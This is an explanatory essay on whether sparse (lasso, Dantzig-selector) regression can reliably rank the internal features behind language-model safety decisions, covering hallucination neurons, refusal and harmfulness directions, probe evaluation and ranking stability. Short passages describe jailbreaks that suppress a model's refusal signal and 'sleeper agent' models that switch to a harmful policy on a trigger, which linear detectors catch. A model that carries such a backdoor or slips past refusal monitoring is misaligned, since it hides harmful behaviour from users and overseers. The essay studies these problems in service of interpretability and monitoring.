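# Can sparse (L1) selection be trusted to rank the features behind a classifier's safety decisions?

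## What a feature ranking is asked to show about a yes-or-no decision

A feature ranking orders a model's measured inputs by how much each one matters to the output. Researchers who study the safety of language models often build one from a sparse regression. They label a set of prompts or answers yes or no (harmful or harmless, true or false), measure many quantities inside the model, and fit an equation under a penalty that leaves most of them out. They then rank the remaining quantities by weight and treat them as the features behind the decision.

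In *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026) asked Gemma 3 4B, a small open language model from Google, 2,000 trivia questions ten times each. They kept the questions that the model answered correctly either every time or never, and recorded 348,160 numbers about its neurons for each labelled response. They then fitted a sparse regression to tell false answers (hallucinations) from true ones. Nine neurons kept a nonzero weight. The regression supports only some of the steps needed to call these the model's hallucination neurons.

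### What goes into the fit

A language model reads and writes text in short pieces called tokens. At each token, every layer holds a list of numbers called activations. One part of the layer, the feed-forward network, expands this list into a longer one and then compresses it again. Each entry in the longer list is a neuron. Gemma 3 4B has 34 layers with 10,240 of these neurons each, for a total of 348,160.

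A very active neuron can still have little effect if its outgoing weights are small. *H-Neurons* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025), the study that Cavus and colleagues set out to check, therefore measures each neuron's contribution to its layer's output. It divides the length of the vector that the neuron alone adds by the length of the whole output, then averages this ratio over the answer's tokens. Because a length is never negative, the result shows how much a neuron contributes but not in which direction.

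In regression, a feature is any measured quantity that the fit can use. Interpretability researchers sometimes mean more by the word. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, reserve it for a structure in the activations that predicts a concept and has a causal effect on it. The broader sense is safer when the question is whether a feature has a causal effect.

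A binary classifier sorts cases into two classes, usually by computing a score and comparing it with a threshold. Logistic regression computes the score as a weighted sum of the features, s = β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …, and converts it into a probability p = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). Equivalently, log(p/(1 − p)) = s, so the logarithm of the odds is linear in the features. The link function is the function that relates the expected outcome to the weighted sum, and the weights β are the coefficients. A coefficient of 0.7 means that one more unit of the feature roughly doubles the odds if the other features are unchanged. Doubling the odds raises a probability of 50 per cent to 67 per cent, but a probability of 90 per cent only to 95 per cent. Coefficients also depend on units, so a length in millimetres gets a coefficient ten times smaller than the same length in centimetres. Ranking features by the size of their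 coefficients therefore makes sense only if the features share a common scale.

When there are far more features than answers, many sets of coefficients would sort the training answers perfectly. The lasso narrows the choice by adding a penalty to the prediction loss, λ(|β₁| + |β₂| + …), where the sum in brackets is the L1 norm of the coefficients and λ is the penalty level. A feature gets a coefficient of exactly zero if using it would lower the prediction loss by less than it would raise the penalty. Raising λ generally leaves fewer features with nonzero coefficients. Which features remain depends heavily on correlation, which measures how closely two features follow each other along a straight line, from −1 through 0 (no linear relation) to 1. If two neurons have a correlation close to 1, either can replace the other in the weighted sum, so keeping both does little to improve the fit.

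A probe is a classifier that researchers train on a network's internal features, and a sparse probe uses only a few of those features. The probe is not part of the network, which runs the same way without it.

A probe can use individual neurons as its candidate features. Barez and colleagues report that single neurons often respond to several unrelated concepts, which makes a weight on a neuron hard to interpret. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are one way to address that problem. An SAE's encoder turns the activations at one place in the network into a much longer list of numbers, called SAE features, only a few of which are nonzero. Its decoder multiplies each number by a direction from a learned dictionary and adds up the results to reproduce the original activations. Standard SAE training also uses an L1 penalty, but it applies to the features' activations on each input and doesn't use yes-or-no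 labels. A sparse probe on SAE features therefore involves two separate selections. The SAE determines which features are active on a given input, and the probe's own penalty determines which features have nonzero weights across all inputs.

The usual measure of a probe's success is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly drawn positive case scores higher than a randomly drawn negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The probe on nine neurons reached 0.811 on held-out answers, which means it scored the hallucinated answer above the true one in about four out of five pairs. AUROC measures how well the probe ranks answers. It doesn't measure whether the neurons are ranked correctly, since a probe on nine different neurons could reach the same figure.

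### What the label stands for

A regression ranks features for the labels it is fitted to. In safety work, those labels may record a fact about the world (whether the prompt asks for something harmful), the model's decision (whether it refused), or the output of another classifier, such as a probe. These labels usually agree, so a ranking made for one is easily mistaken for a ranking for another.

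Zhao, Huang and colleagues, in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, distinguished harmfulness from refusal by collecting harmful instructions that a model accepted and harmless ones that it refused. They read the activations at two positions, the last token of the user's instruction and the last token of the whole prompt, which comes after the formatting that closes the user's turn. The activations for accepted harmful instructions were closer to those for other harmful instructions at the end of the instruction, but closer to those for other accepted instructions at the end of the prompt.

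The same researchers then tried steering, which means adding a chosen direction to the activations while the model runs. Steering along either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction made models refuse harmless instructions. The effects differed when the researchers appended a question that asked the model to reply "Certainly" if the prompt could cause harm and "No" otherwise. For a harmless instruction, steering along the harmfulness direction changed the reply from "No" to "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

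A jailbreak is a prompt written to get round a model's refusals. When one succeeds, the model has accepted the prompt, so features selected to predict refusal should give it a low score. Zhao and colleagues found that some jailbreaks suppress the refusal signal while the harmfulness signal stays strong. A monitor for dangerous requests therefore needs the features that track harmfulness, even though an engineer would need those that track refusal to explain why the model let a request through.

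Hallucination labels come from comparing the model's output with an answer key, and small labelling choices change the target. Gao and colleagues left out questions to which the model kept replying that it did not know. Cavus and colleagues count an explicit refusal as incorrect, so ten refusals in a row count as a hallucinated sample, and a neuron that tracks declining to answer could get a nonzero weight. Gao and colleagues also gave the regression two rows per response, one averaged over the tokens that state the answer and one over the remaining words. They labelled only the answer-token rows from false responses as positive, to screen out neurons that are active whatever the model writes. But half of the answer-token rows are positive and none of the others are, so a neuron that responds to any answer token, true or false, also helps to predict this label.

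A probe's output is a narrower target, because the probe is an equation that the researchers fitted themselves. Its coefficients account for its score exactly, whatever the language model does with the same features. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) makes a similar distinction outside language models. People who are denied loans want to know why the lender's model turned them down, so the explanation should follow the model. A biologist who fits a model to look for causes wants the features that matter in the organism. The paper compares two versions of Shapley values, which divide a prediction among the features. One version was better at showing applicants how to change the prediction, while the other recovered more of the true features from a lasso fit. The better ranking therefore depends on the purpose of the explanation, even for a simple linear model.

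### What the ranking has to support

The statement that certain neurons are behind a model's hallucinations can mean that they predict hallucination, that only they predict it, or that changing them would change the model's answers. Evidence for one of these claims may not support the others. Cavus and colleagues tested the three claims separately and found that the neurons predicted hallucination well and had a small causal effect, but were not unique.

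Claims about prediction need to be tested on cases that the fit has not seen and compared with a baseline. A high score alone is weak evidence that the network represents the property. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) gives three reasons for this. A flexible probe can learn the task by itself, probes do well even on networks with random weights, and the network may never use the information that a probe extracts. Barez and colleagues describe a control task as one remedy. Researchers give the inputs random labels, train the same probe on them, and subtract its accuracy from the accuracy on the real labels. A small difference suggests that the accuracy on the real labels comes from the probe's own capacity.

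For some purposes a predictive claim is enough. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment by MacDiarmid and others on "sleeper agents", models that behave normally until a trigger, such as a particular year in the prompt, sets off a harmful policy. A linear detector built from generic contrasts, such as answering yes or no to a question about doing something dangerous, separated triggered from ordinary inputs with an AUROC above 0.99. Such a detector can be useful as an alarm without any account of the mechanism, as long as new inputs resemble those on which it was shown to work.

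The accuracy of the selected features cannot show that they are unique, because it would be just as high if a hundred other sets worked equally well. One can check for alternatives by deleting the selected features, refitting and seeing whether performance falls. If it holds up, the first list was one of several. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) uses the term equivalence class for hypotheses that the available evidence cannot distinguish. With a sparse fit, one can often report only a group of interchangeable neurons, of which the regression happened to keep one. Any claim of uniqueness is also limited to the candidates included in the fit, so a fit over feed-forward neurons cannot rule out a better predictor in an unmeasured part of the network.

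Causal claims need an intervention, which changes the feature inside the running model. Joshi and colleagues use refusal to explain how decodability differs from causation. If the model refuses more often when a layer's activations h take certain values, then p(refusal | h) differs from p(refusal), and refusal is decodable from that layer. The causal quantity is p(refusal | do(h = h′)), the frequency of refusal when the experimenter sets the activations to h′ and lets the rest of the computation run. It can differ from p(refusal | h) because an earlier layer may encode another concept that drives both the activations and the refusal. The layer would then predict refusal, but resetting its activations would not change how often the model refuses.

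A successful intervention shows that changing this layer changes refusal under the tested conditions. It does not show that the layer is *the* refusal mechanism or that the effect would carry over to new jailbreaks. If an intervention fails, the model may still use the feature, because, as Barez and colleagues note, a redundant pathway may keep the behaviour going. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes whether a feature predicts a text's sentiment, can be used to steer sentiment, or mediates the model's own decision about sentiment. Steering can succeed through a route that the model does not ordinarily use, so even a clear effect does not establish that the feature mediates the decision.

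Published work often blurs these distinctions. Joshi and colleagues annotated 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers and judged that roughly half could be read as claiming more than the method supports. They inferred the strength of each claim from verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates", which some writers use loosely, so the figure reflects how often readers could be misled more than how often the papers are wrong.

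### Whether the list would come out the same

A list of features may change when the data or the penalty changes, and a ranking can be stable under one change but not the other.

To test stability under new data, researchers resample the cases, refit the model, and count how often each feature is selected. *Stability Selection* (2008) defines a feature's selection probability as its chance of being selected when the model is fitted to a random half of the sample. Its selection frequency is the share of actual resamples in which it is selected. Whole lists can be compared by Jaccard similarity, the number of features in both lists divided by the number in either. Two lists of nine that share six features score 6/12, or 0.5. *An information theoretic approach to quantify the stability of feature selection* (2024) names Jaccard similarity and Kuncheva's index among the most widely accepted measures.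 Kuncheva's index corrects for overlap by chance, which is close to zero for lists of nine from 348,160 candidates, so the same pair scores about 0.67. Readers therefore need to know which measure was used before calling a score high or low.

Lasso rankings can be somewhat unstable even in easy conditions. *S-LIME* (2021) reports a toy experiment with independent features, no noise and 1,000 cases per run, in which the strengths of three features were 1, 0.75 and 0.7. The strongest always entered the lasso first, but the other two swapped places in about a fifth of the runs. The swaps happened because random sampling sometimes reversed the small gap between second and third place, not because the features were correlated.

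A ranking is stable under the penalty if the features keep the same order as λ varies on one fixed dataset. As λ falls from a value at which every coefficient is zero, features enter the model one after another. *Fast Identification of Biological Pathways Associated with a Quantitative Trait* (2012), a genetics paper, describes ranking features by this order of entry or by how often they are selected across subsamples. A third method is to fix λ and sort the features by the size of their coefficients. These methods can give different rankings. A feature that enters early can also leave again at a smaller λ, and *Simulation-calibration testing for inference in Lasso regressions* (2024) sets this possibility aside by definition to obtain a clean sequence.

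The length of the list also depends on the penalty. Cavus and colleagues fixed it in advance (at C = 1.0, where C is the inverse of λ), and another value could have selected a very different number of neurons. Gao and colleagues searched for the value that gave the highest sum of the probe's accuracy on held-out answers and the model's accuracy on trivia with the selected neurons suppressed. This is a sensible compromise for someone who plans to edit the model, but it means the number of "hallucination neurons" depends partly on the search. Accuracy can stay level as λ varies even while the selected features change, so stable accuracy doesn't show that the list is stable.

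A ranking can be stable across penalty levels but not across samples, or the reverse. If two neurons are nearly identical, one may rank first at every penalty level on one sample, and the other may do so on the next. Conversely, a broad feature may enter first in every resample at a high penalty but drop out in every resample at a lower one, once two more specific features together replace it.

A stable ranking can still misidentify which features are relevant. *False Discoveries Occur Early on the Lasso Path* (2015) shows that irrelevant features enter the path among relevant ones even when the true effects are strong and the correlations very low. A stable ranking can also favor a feature that has no causal effect. Suppose most false answers come from questions on obscure subjects. A neuron that tracks obscurity could then be selected in every resample and rank first at every penalty, even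 if switching it off would not change any answers.

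## How the lasso and the Dantzig selector choose and order features

The lasso and the Dantzig selector are two ways to fit a sparse regression when the outcome is an ordinary number. Sparse regression for yes-or-no labels extends this simpler case. Both methods depend on the correlation between each feature and the part of the outcome that the model leaves unexplained, but they use it differently, so they can return different lists of features.

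### The two optimisation problems

Suppose there are n cases and p features. The list y contains the n outcomes. The table X has one row per case and one column per feature, and X_j is the column for feature j. Linear regression assumes that y = Xβ + z, where β is a list of p unknown coefficients and z is random noise with variance σ². For any candidate β, the residual r = y − Xβ is the difference between the actual outcomes and the predicted ones.

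It helps to shift the outcome and every feature to mean zero and to rescale each column of X to length one. Then X_jᵀr, the sum of the entry-by-entry products of X_j and r, is proportional to the correlation between feature j and the residual. Statisticians often loosely call the product itself a "correlation".

The lasso solves this problem:

minimise ½‖y − Xβ‖² + λ‖β‖₁

The first term is half the sum of squared residuals. The second is the L1 penalty, where ‖β‖₁ denotes the L1 norm.

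Candès and Tao (2007), in *The Dantzig selector*, proposed an alternative and named it after George Dantzig, the founder of linear programming:

minimise ‖β‖₁ subject to |X_jᵀ(y − Xβ)| ≤ λ for every feature j

Here λ is a tolerance. Among the coefficient lists that leave no feature with a residual correlation above λ, the selector takes one with the smallest L1 norm. When λ = 0, the constraint becomes X_jᵀr = 0 for every j, which is the condition for ordinary least squares, so a positive tolerance means solving the least-squares equations approximately. The problem can be written as a linear programme, with a linear objective and linear constraints. To remove the absolute values from the L1 norm, one adds a variable u_j for each feature, requires −u_j ≤ β_j ≤ u_j, and minimises the sum of the u_j.

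The Dantzig selector limits the residual's correlation with each column of X because a limit on the individual residuals can miss an important feature. Candès and Tao give the example of a residual that exactly equals one of the columns. Since the column has length one, each of its n entries may be only about 1/√n, which can be smaller than the noise. A limit on individual residuals would then leave the feature out, even though it explains everything that remains. Its correlation with the residual is large, so the Dantzig constraint forces the fit to account for it.

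The lasso and the Dantzig selector choose coefficients from the same set of candidates. The lasso takes those with the smallest fitted values, and the Dantzig selector takes those with the smallest L1 norm. Meinshausen, Rocha and Yu (2007) point this out in *Discussion*, a comment on the Dantzig selector paper, where they note that the lasso can also be written as minimising ½‖Xβ‖² under the Dantzig constraint.

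### Why the lasso's selected features tie

At the lasso's minimum, no small change to a coefficient can lower the total. If we change β_j by a small amount ε, the residual becomes r − εX_j, so the first term changes by −εX_jᵀr, plus a negligible term in ε². If β_j is positive, the penalty changes by λε, and the total changes by ε(λ − X_jᵀr). Since ε can be positive or negative, the total could fall unless X_jᵀr = λ. The same reasoning for a negative β_j gives X_jᵀr = −λ. If β_j is zero, a change in either direction raises the penalty by λ|ε|, which outweighs any gain in fit as long as |X_jᵀr| ≤ λ.

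In a lasso solution, every selected feature has the same absolute correlation with the residual, and no other feature has a larger one. *The Lasso Problem and Uniqueness* (2012) uses the term "equicorrelation set" for the features at this maximum. Residual correlations therefore cannot rank the selected features, since a feature with a coefficient of 500 has the same absolute correlation as one with a coefficient of 5. A ranking has to come from the coefficients, or from the order in which features enter as λ falls.

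*Discussion* (Efron, Hastie and Tibshirani, 2007), another comment on the same paper, describes how that order arises. At a high enough λ, all coefficients are zero and the residual equals the outcome y. As λ falls, the first feature to enter is the one most correlated with the outcome. Its coefficient grows, which reduces its correlation with the residual, until a second feature has an equally large correlation and enters too. The two coefficients then change together so that both correlations fall at the same rate, until a third feature's correlation equals theirs. A feature whose coefficient returns to zero drops out. The resulting sequence of fits is the lasso path. Only the first entry is determined solely by a feature's correlation with the outcome, because each later entry depends on what the earlier features have already explained.

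If the features are uncorrelated, each lasso coefficient depends only on its own feature. Its size is |X_jᵀy| − λ, or zero if that is negative, a rule known as soft thresholding. With products X_jᵀy of 5, 3 and 1 and λ = 2, the coefficients are 3, 1 and 0. Without a penalty they would be 5, 3 and 1, so the lasso shrinks the coefficients that stay nonzero by equal amounts and keeps their order. The Dantzig selector gives the same answer here, and features enter the model in order of coefficient size, largest first.

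Correlated features complicate selection for both methods, but the Dantzig selector also lacks the lasso's requirement that selected features share the largest absolute residual correlation. Its constraint applies equally to selected and unselected features, so a selected feature can have a residual correlation below the tolerance and an unselected one can be exactly at it. Changing β_j by ε changes the residual correlation of every other feature k by −εX_kᵀX_j. The Dantzig selector may therefore include a feature for its effect on other features that are at the tolerance, even if that feature's own residual correlation is well below it.

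### The diabetes comparison

Efron and colleagues showed this on data from 442 diabetes patients, with 64 standardised predictors (the original variables and their interactions). They compared the two methods at the same L1 norm, 1734.79, where each had 12 nonzero coefficients. They printed results for only the first 12 predictors, and the seven of these that the lasso selected are listed below, ordered by coefficient size.

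| Variable | Lasso coefficient | Lasso residual correlation | Dantzig coefficient | Dantzig residual correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 502.9 | 83.64 | 543.8 | 62.53 |
| 9 | 463.5 | 83.64 | 455.3 | 83.49 |
| 4 | 233.6 | 83.64 | 223.6 | 83.49 |
| 7 | −164.1 | −83.64 | −155.5 | −83.49 |
| 2 | −77.0 | −83.64 | −73.1 | −83.49 |
| 12 | 29.7 | 83.64 | 13.1 | 83.49 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 83.64 | 0 | 83.49 |

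Efron and colleagues found the Dantzig selector's choices counterintuitive. The selector leaves out variable 10, although no feature has a higher residual correlation. Of the 64 features, it gives the largest coefficient to variable 3, whose residual correlation is much lower. This lowers the maximum correlation slightly, from 83.64 to 83.49, but the lasso has the smaller mean squared error, 2827.4 against 2829.4.

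The two methods rank the first six variables in the same order, though. They differ only on variable 10, which has the smallest lasso coefficient in the table. A reader who looked only at the top few features would therefore reach the same conclusion from either fit, but the choice of method would matter if every nonzero coefficient were treated as a discovery.

Candès and Tao (2007), in *Rejoinder*, defended the omission of variable 10. They described it as the variable most correlated with the response. The table by Efron and colleagues gives correlations with the residual instead, but Candès and Tao's argument applies to both. Suppose the outcome depends on two features, and a third is well correlated with their weighted sum. A good method should select the pair and leave out the third, even if the third has the highest correlation. They saw it as an advantage of the Dantzig selector that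 it is "not greedy" in this sense.

Meinshausen and colleagues had worked through a case of this kind, and their results don't support the advantage. Their noiseless example had two independent features with equal effects and a third feature with no effect, whose correlation with each of the other two was r. Both methods selected the correct pair when r was below 0.5 and gave the third feature a nonzero coefficient when r was above 0.5. At exactly 0.5, the lasso still selected the correct pair, but the Dantzig selector had many equally good solutions, ranging from the correct pair alone to the irrelevant feature alone. The irrepresentable condition, which limits how well relevant features can jointly approximate an irrelevant one, stops holding at this threshold.

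Ties of this kind are rare in continuous data. Dicker and Lin (2012), in *Parallelism, uniqueness, and large-sample asymptotics for the Dantzig selector*, proved that both methods have a unique solution with probability 1 if the features come from a continuous distribution. Their result doesn't cover word indicators, or SAE features that are exactly zero on most inputs.

Efron and colleagues also ran simulations with known coefficients. In the first, each of 1,000 datasets had 25 cases and 100 features, 15 of which had an effect. The lasso's coefficients were closer to the true ones than the Dantzig selector's at every L1 norm they tried. When all 100 features had an effect, the lasso was only slightly better. With 100 cases and 25 features, five of which had an effect, the two methods were nearly indistinguishable. They concluded that they had "little reason to recommend the Dantzig selector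 over the Lasso".

Candès and Tao objected that 15 real features with only 25 cases is "hardly sparse at all", since accurate estimation needs four or five cases per real feature. They ran the lasso 500 times in this setting, and its median relative error was about 0.68 even when it was given the true L1 norm. Setting every coefficient to zero would give an error of 1. Their objection is fair and weakens the evidence against the Dantzig selector, but it is not evidence in the selector's favour. In their own experiments, Candès and Tao found the two methods roughly equal.

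Meinshausen and colleagues simulated data with 40 cases and 60 features, ten of which affected the outcome. The lasso did at least as well as the Dantzig selector in every setting, and its advantage was largest when the features were highly correlated and the noise was low. The Dantzig coefficients also changed more abruptly as the tolerance λ varied, so a small change in λ can reorder the features even when the two methods have similar error.

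### What the error bounds guarantee

The main argument for the Dantzig selector was theoretical. Suppose that only S of the p true coefficients are nonzero. Someone who knew which ones could fit those S features by least squares, with a total squared error of roughly Sσ². Candès and Tao proved that the Dantzig selector comes close to this without that knowledge. With the tolerance set to σ√(2 log p), its coefficients satisfy, with high probability,

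‖β̂ − β‖² ≤ C² · (2 log p) · Sσ²

where β̂ is the estimate and C is about 4 in the best case. The factor 2 log p is the price of not knowing which features are real. It grows slowly, reaching only about 25 for the 348,160 neuron measurements in the hallucination study by Cavus and colleagues. Together with C² = 16, however, it puts the guarantee at about 400 times the error of someone who knew the right features.

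The bound also requires the features to be nearly uncorrelated. The theorem requires δ + θ < 1, where δ measures how far any 2S columns are from being mutually perpendicular and θ measures the overlap between separate groups of S and 2S columns. If two features have correlation ρ, both constants are at least |ρ|, so a single pair with a correlation of 0.5 breaks the condition. Candès and Tao acknowledge that checking the full condition is computationally unrealistic. They also argue that when it fails, accurate estimates may still be possible for most sparse sets of coefficients, for instance when the real features only partly overlap with a group of interdependent ones.

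The theory came from settings where engineers design the measurements, such as medical scanners and radio receivers, and can keep the columns of X nearly uncorrelated. Candès and Tao recommend the selector with confidence only for problems where the condition holds. They mention genetics as another case where the coefficients matter more than the predictions, since researchers test 100,000 locations on the genome to find the few that influence a trait. But they add that they don't necessarily recommend an L1 method for it. Finding the neurons behind a decision is more like the genetics problem than the scanner problem, because the network's training determines the correlations and the researcher can't change them.

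When Candès and Tao replied to their critics, they did not know whether the lasso had a comparable guarantee. Bickel, Ritov and Tsybakov (2008), in *Simultaneous analysis of Lasso and Dantzig selector*, proved that it does, under weaker conditions on the correlations. For both methods, the sum of the absolute errors in the coefficients is at most a constant times σS√(log p / n), with a different constant for each method. This removed the main theoretical reason for preferring the Dantzig selector. Meinshausen and colleagues gave a condition on the correlations under which the lasso and Dantzig paths are identical, and it always holds when there are only two features. James, Radchenko and Lv (2009), in *DASSO*, found that an algorithm for tracing the Dantzig path is very similar to the one for the lasso.

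These bounds limit the total error in the coefficients, but they don't guarantee a correct ranking. Two features whose true effects differ by less than that error can be ranked in the wrong order, and an irrelevant feature can have a small nonzero coefficient. Bickel and colleagues also bound the number of features that the lasso selects, but their limit is at least 64 times the number of relevant ones.

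### Yes-or-no outcomes

For a yes-or-no outcome Y, coded as 1 or 0, the logistic model predicts the probability μ that Y = 1 for each case, and the residual is Y − μ. If a harmful prompt (Y = 1) has a predicted probability of 0.8, its residual is 0.2. The score for feature j, X_jᵀ(Y − μ), is the rate at which the log-likelihood, the usual measure of fit for such models, rises as β_j increases.

James and Radchenko (2009), in *A generalized Dantzig selector with shrinkage tuning*, replaced the residual correlation in the Dantzig constraint with the score:

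minimise ‖β‖₁ subject to |X_jᵀ(Y − μ)| ≤ λ for every feature j

Because μ is a curved function of β, the constraints are no longer linear, and James and Radchenko have to solve a series of linear programmes rather than one. From the current coefficients, they compute each case's predicted probability μᵢ and its variance Vᵢ = μᵢ(1 − μᵢ). They replace the yes-or-no outcome with an adjusted one, Zᵢ = xᵢᵀβ + (Yᵢ − μᵢ)/Vᵢ, where xᵢ holds the features of case i. They multiply each case's adjusted outcome and features by √Vᵢ, apply the ordinary Dantzig selector, and repeat these steps with the new coefficients.

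If the coefficients stop changing, they satisfy the original constraint, but no theorem guarantees that they will stop. James and Radchenko report that the procedure converges quickly when the solution is sparse, but that with many features and a low tolerance it sometimes alternates between two similar estimates. They suggest using either. The choice is harmless for prediction, but it could change how the features rank.

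L1 logistic regression, the lasso's counterpart, minimises the negative log-likelihood plus λ‖β‖₁. *Feature Selection in Generalized Linear models via the Lasso* (Mathur, Moka and Botev, 2023) sets out the standard algorithm, which also repeats a weighted linear fit, but with the lasso in place of the Dantzig selector. Unlike the generalised Dantzig selector's problem, this one is convex, so every local minimum is a global minimum. *SIGLE* (2022) gives the conditions that a solution must satisfy, which are that every selected feature has an absolute score of exactly λ and no other feature has a larger one. Any coefficients that meet these conditions are optimal, so software can use them to check a solution. The selected features therefore tie in L1 logistic regression, as they do in the lasso, whereas the generalised Dantzig selector, like the original, can give them different scores.

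Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *An Efficient Approach for Identifying Important Biomarkers for Biomedical Diagnosis*, avoid the repeated fits by replacing the logistic curve with a straight line, which leaves a single linear programme. They rank features by the order in which their coefficients reach zero as the tolerance rises, with the last ranked highest. They applied this to blood lipids from 150 people with Parkinson's disease and 100 without. A classifier built on the selected lipids had an average AUROC of 0.709 on held-out people when selection used all the data, but 0.6 when it used only the training data. Most of the apparent improvement over chance therefore came from using the test cases to select lipids, and this mistake is just as easy to make with a sparse probe.

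### Shrinkage and refitting

The L1 norm keeps the list short by pulling coefficients towards zero, including those of features with real effects. James and Radchenko show this in a simulation with a yes-or-no outcome, 100 cases and 20 independent features. Five features had a true coefficient of 5, and the rest had zero. As λ fell, the five real features entered first, with a clear gap before any others followed. But in that gap their estimated coefficients were only about 1, which means that a one-unit increase in a feature was estimated to multiply the odds by about 2.7, when the true figure was about 148.

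A lower λ reduces the shrinkage but lets in irrelevant features. Researchers usually choose λ for predictive accuracy, which tends to favour a lower λ. In a larger simulation with 100 cases and 105 features, five of them relevant, James and Radchenko chose λ by performance on separate validation data. Both L1 logistic regression and the generalised Dantzig selector typically selected about 21 of the 100 irrelevant features. Together with the five relevant features, that makes a list of about 26, which may predict well even though most of the features on it are false discoveries.

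The remedy is to separate the two jobs. A first fit with a high λ selects the features, and a second fit with little or no shrinkage estimates their coefficients. In the version that Candès and Tao recommend, which they call the Gauss–Dantzig selector, the second step is ordinary least squares on the selected features. James and Radchenko propose three alternatives for the second step:

- The double Dantzig applies the generalised Dantzig selector again with a lower tolerance.
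- The ridge Dantzig penalises the squares of the coefficients, which shrinks them without setting any to zero.
- The interpolated Dantzig takes a weighted average of the shrunken coefficients and the unpenalised ones.

In the simulation with 105 features, the double Dantzig selected about one irrelevant feature and missed almost none of the real ones. It also cut the typical error in the coefficients by more than half. Much of the improvement in selection comes from the second step correcting the shrinkage, which lets the first step use a high λ. These were favourable conditions, with five equally strong effects and independent features. When James and Radchenko gave every pair of features a correlation of 0.2, the double Dantzig selected three to four irrelevant features instead of one.

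Refitting cannot recover a real feature that the selection step missed. It can change the order of the selected features, so anyone who ranks features by coefficient should state whether they used the shrunken or the refitted values.

### Two rankings from one fit

The path also shows why order of entry and absolute coefficient can rank features differently. A feature's coefficient starts at zero, so a feature that has just entered has a small one. Further along the path, that feature can overtake an earlier one if its coefficient grows faster in absolute value.

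In James and Radchenko's analysis of 4,601 emails, sorted into spam and genuine mail, the order in which features entered the model differed widely from their ranking by coefficient size. The candidate features were the frequencies of 57 common words and characters. "hp" entered first, with a refitted coefficient of −1.69, but ranks only sixth by absolute coefficient among the eleven words and characters they list. The dollar sign entered fifth but had by far the largest coefficient, 7.74. Part of the gap may come from the units, since one more unit of frequency is a bigger change for a rare character than for a common word. The messages had been sent to a Hewlett-Packard employee, so "hp" was a good sign of genuine mail in that inbox and would probably be useless in most others.

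A feature with a large coefficient can also be less likely to survive resampling than one that enters early. In the same paper, James and Radchenko used 1,430 features to predict whether an image on a web page was an advertisement. Among the first nine features to enter, the sixth, whether the link contained "adclick", had the largest coefficient, 6.84. When they refitted the model to resampled data, the 95 per cent interval for this coefficient ran from 0 to 7.71. The first three features to enter had smaller coefficients, but their intervals excluded zero. Order of entry was a better guide than coefficient size to which features would survive resampling, which is what selection frequency measures directly.

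### How rescaling changes both rankings

Both rankings depend on the units of the features. If we multiply a column by three, its product with the residual also triples, so the feature enters earlier, at a higher λ. A third of the original coefficient now makes the same contribution and incurs a third of the penalty, so the feature can enter earlier and still have a smaller coefficient.

Suppose two uncorrelated features, A and B, have columns of unit length, and their products with the outcome are 3 and 4. At λ = 2 their coefficients are 1 and 2, and B ranks first by both order of entry and coefficient size. Tripling A's values doesn't change its relation to the outcome, but it raises their product to 9, so A enters before B. A's coefficient falls from 1 to 0.78, so B still ranks first by coefficient size. Converted back to the original units, A's coefficient is 2.33, which would put A first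 by size too.

The usual remedy is to standardise each feature by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Mathur and colleagues note that this is equivalent to keeping the original features and multiplying each one's penalty by its standard deviation. The ranking then no longer depends on the units of measurement, but treating a change of one standard deviation as equal across features is still a choice. The neuron contributions that Gao and colleagues measured are all ratios, but some neurons vary far more than others from one answer to the next. Standardising them can affect which neurons stay in the model.

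Larsson and Wallin (2025), in *The Choice of Normalization Influences Shrinkage in Regularized Regression*, fitted the lasso to four real datasets, once after standardising the features and once after dividing each feature by its largest absolute value. The first features to enter the model differed between the two scalings. In one dataset, the five features with the largest coefficients after standardising all had coefficients of zero under the other scaling.

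The effect is strongest for features that are rarely active. Larsson and Wallin analysed features that are either on or off, where q is the share of cases in which a feature is on. If such features are uncorrelated and there is no noise, each one enters when λ falls to nβ(q − q²)/s, where β is the feature's true coefficient and s is the number by which the researcher divides the feature. Without rescaling, a feature that is on in 1 per cent of cases enters at a λ about 25 times lower than one with the same coefficient that is on in half of them. Standardising reduces the gap to a factor of about five. In a simulation with 500 cases and 1,000 features, 20 of which had equal effects, the unscaled lasso consistently gave a coefficient of zero to whichever of those 20 had the most uneven split, 99 to 1.

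Dividing by the variance, q − q², removes the dependence on q from the formula, but it also magnifies the noise in rare features. With this scaling, a feature's chance of selection approaches 1 as it becomes rarer, even if it has no effect. With standardised features, the chance of selecting a feature that has a real effect instead falls to that of an irrelevant one as it becomes rarer. Many SAE features are active on only a small share of inputs, although they are not binary. A feature that responds to one unusual kind of dangerous request could therefore rank low because such requests are rare in the dataset, even if its activation is a very reliable sign of danger.

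## How correlated features mislead sparse selection

Correlated features can distort a sparse ranking in two ways. If two features are nearly identical, the fit may keep either one, more or less by chance. The fit may also select a decoy, which is an irrelevant feature that resembles a combination of several relevant ones but adds nothing to them. Suppose a dangerous subject and a request for instructions each make a prompt more harmful. Two neurons that both respond to dangerous subjects are near-duplicates. A neuron that responds to military training manuals is a decoy. It correlates with both causes, so it can predict harm better than a neuron that tracks only one of them.

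### Duplicates

Suppose features A and B have identical values in every case. Their contribution to the weighted sum is β_A·A + β_B·B = (β_A + β_B)·A, so the predictions and the loss depend only on the total β_A + β_B. If the two coefficients have the same sign, the L1 norm also depends only on the total. For a total of 2, the splits (2, 0), (1, 1) and (0.5, 1.5) all have the same loss and penalty. A split with opposite signs, such as (3, −1), gives the same predictions but doubles the norm, so it is never optimal. The argument uses only the weighted sum and the L1 norm, so it also holds for L1 logistic regression and the Dantzig selector. Because the data cannot determine which split is right, the one the software returns depends on details such as the algorithm, and feature A may come first in the ranking or not appear at all.

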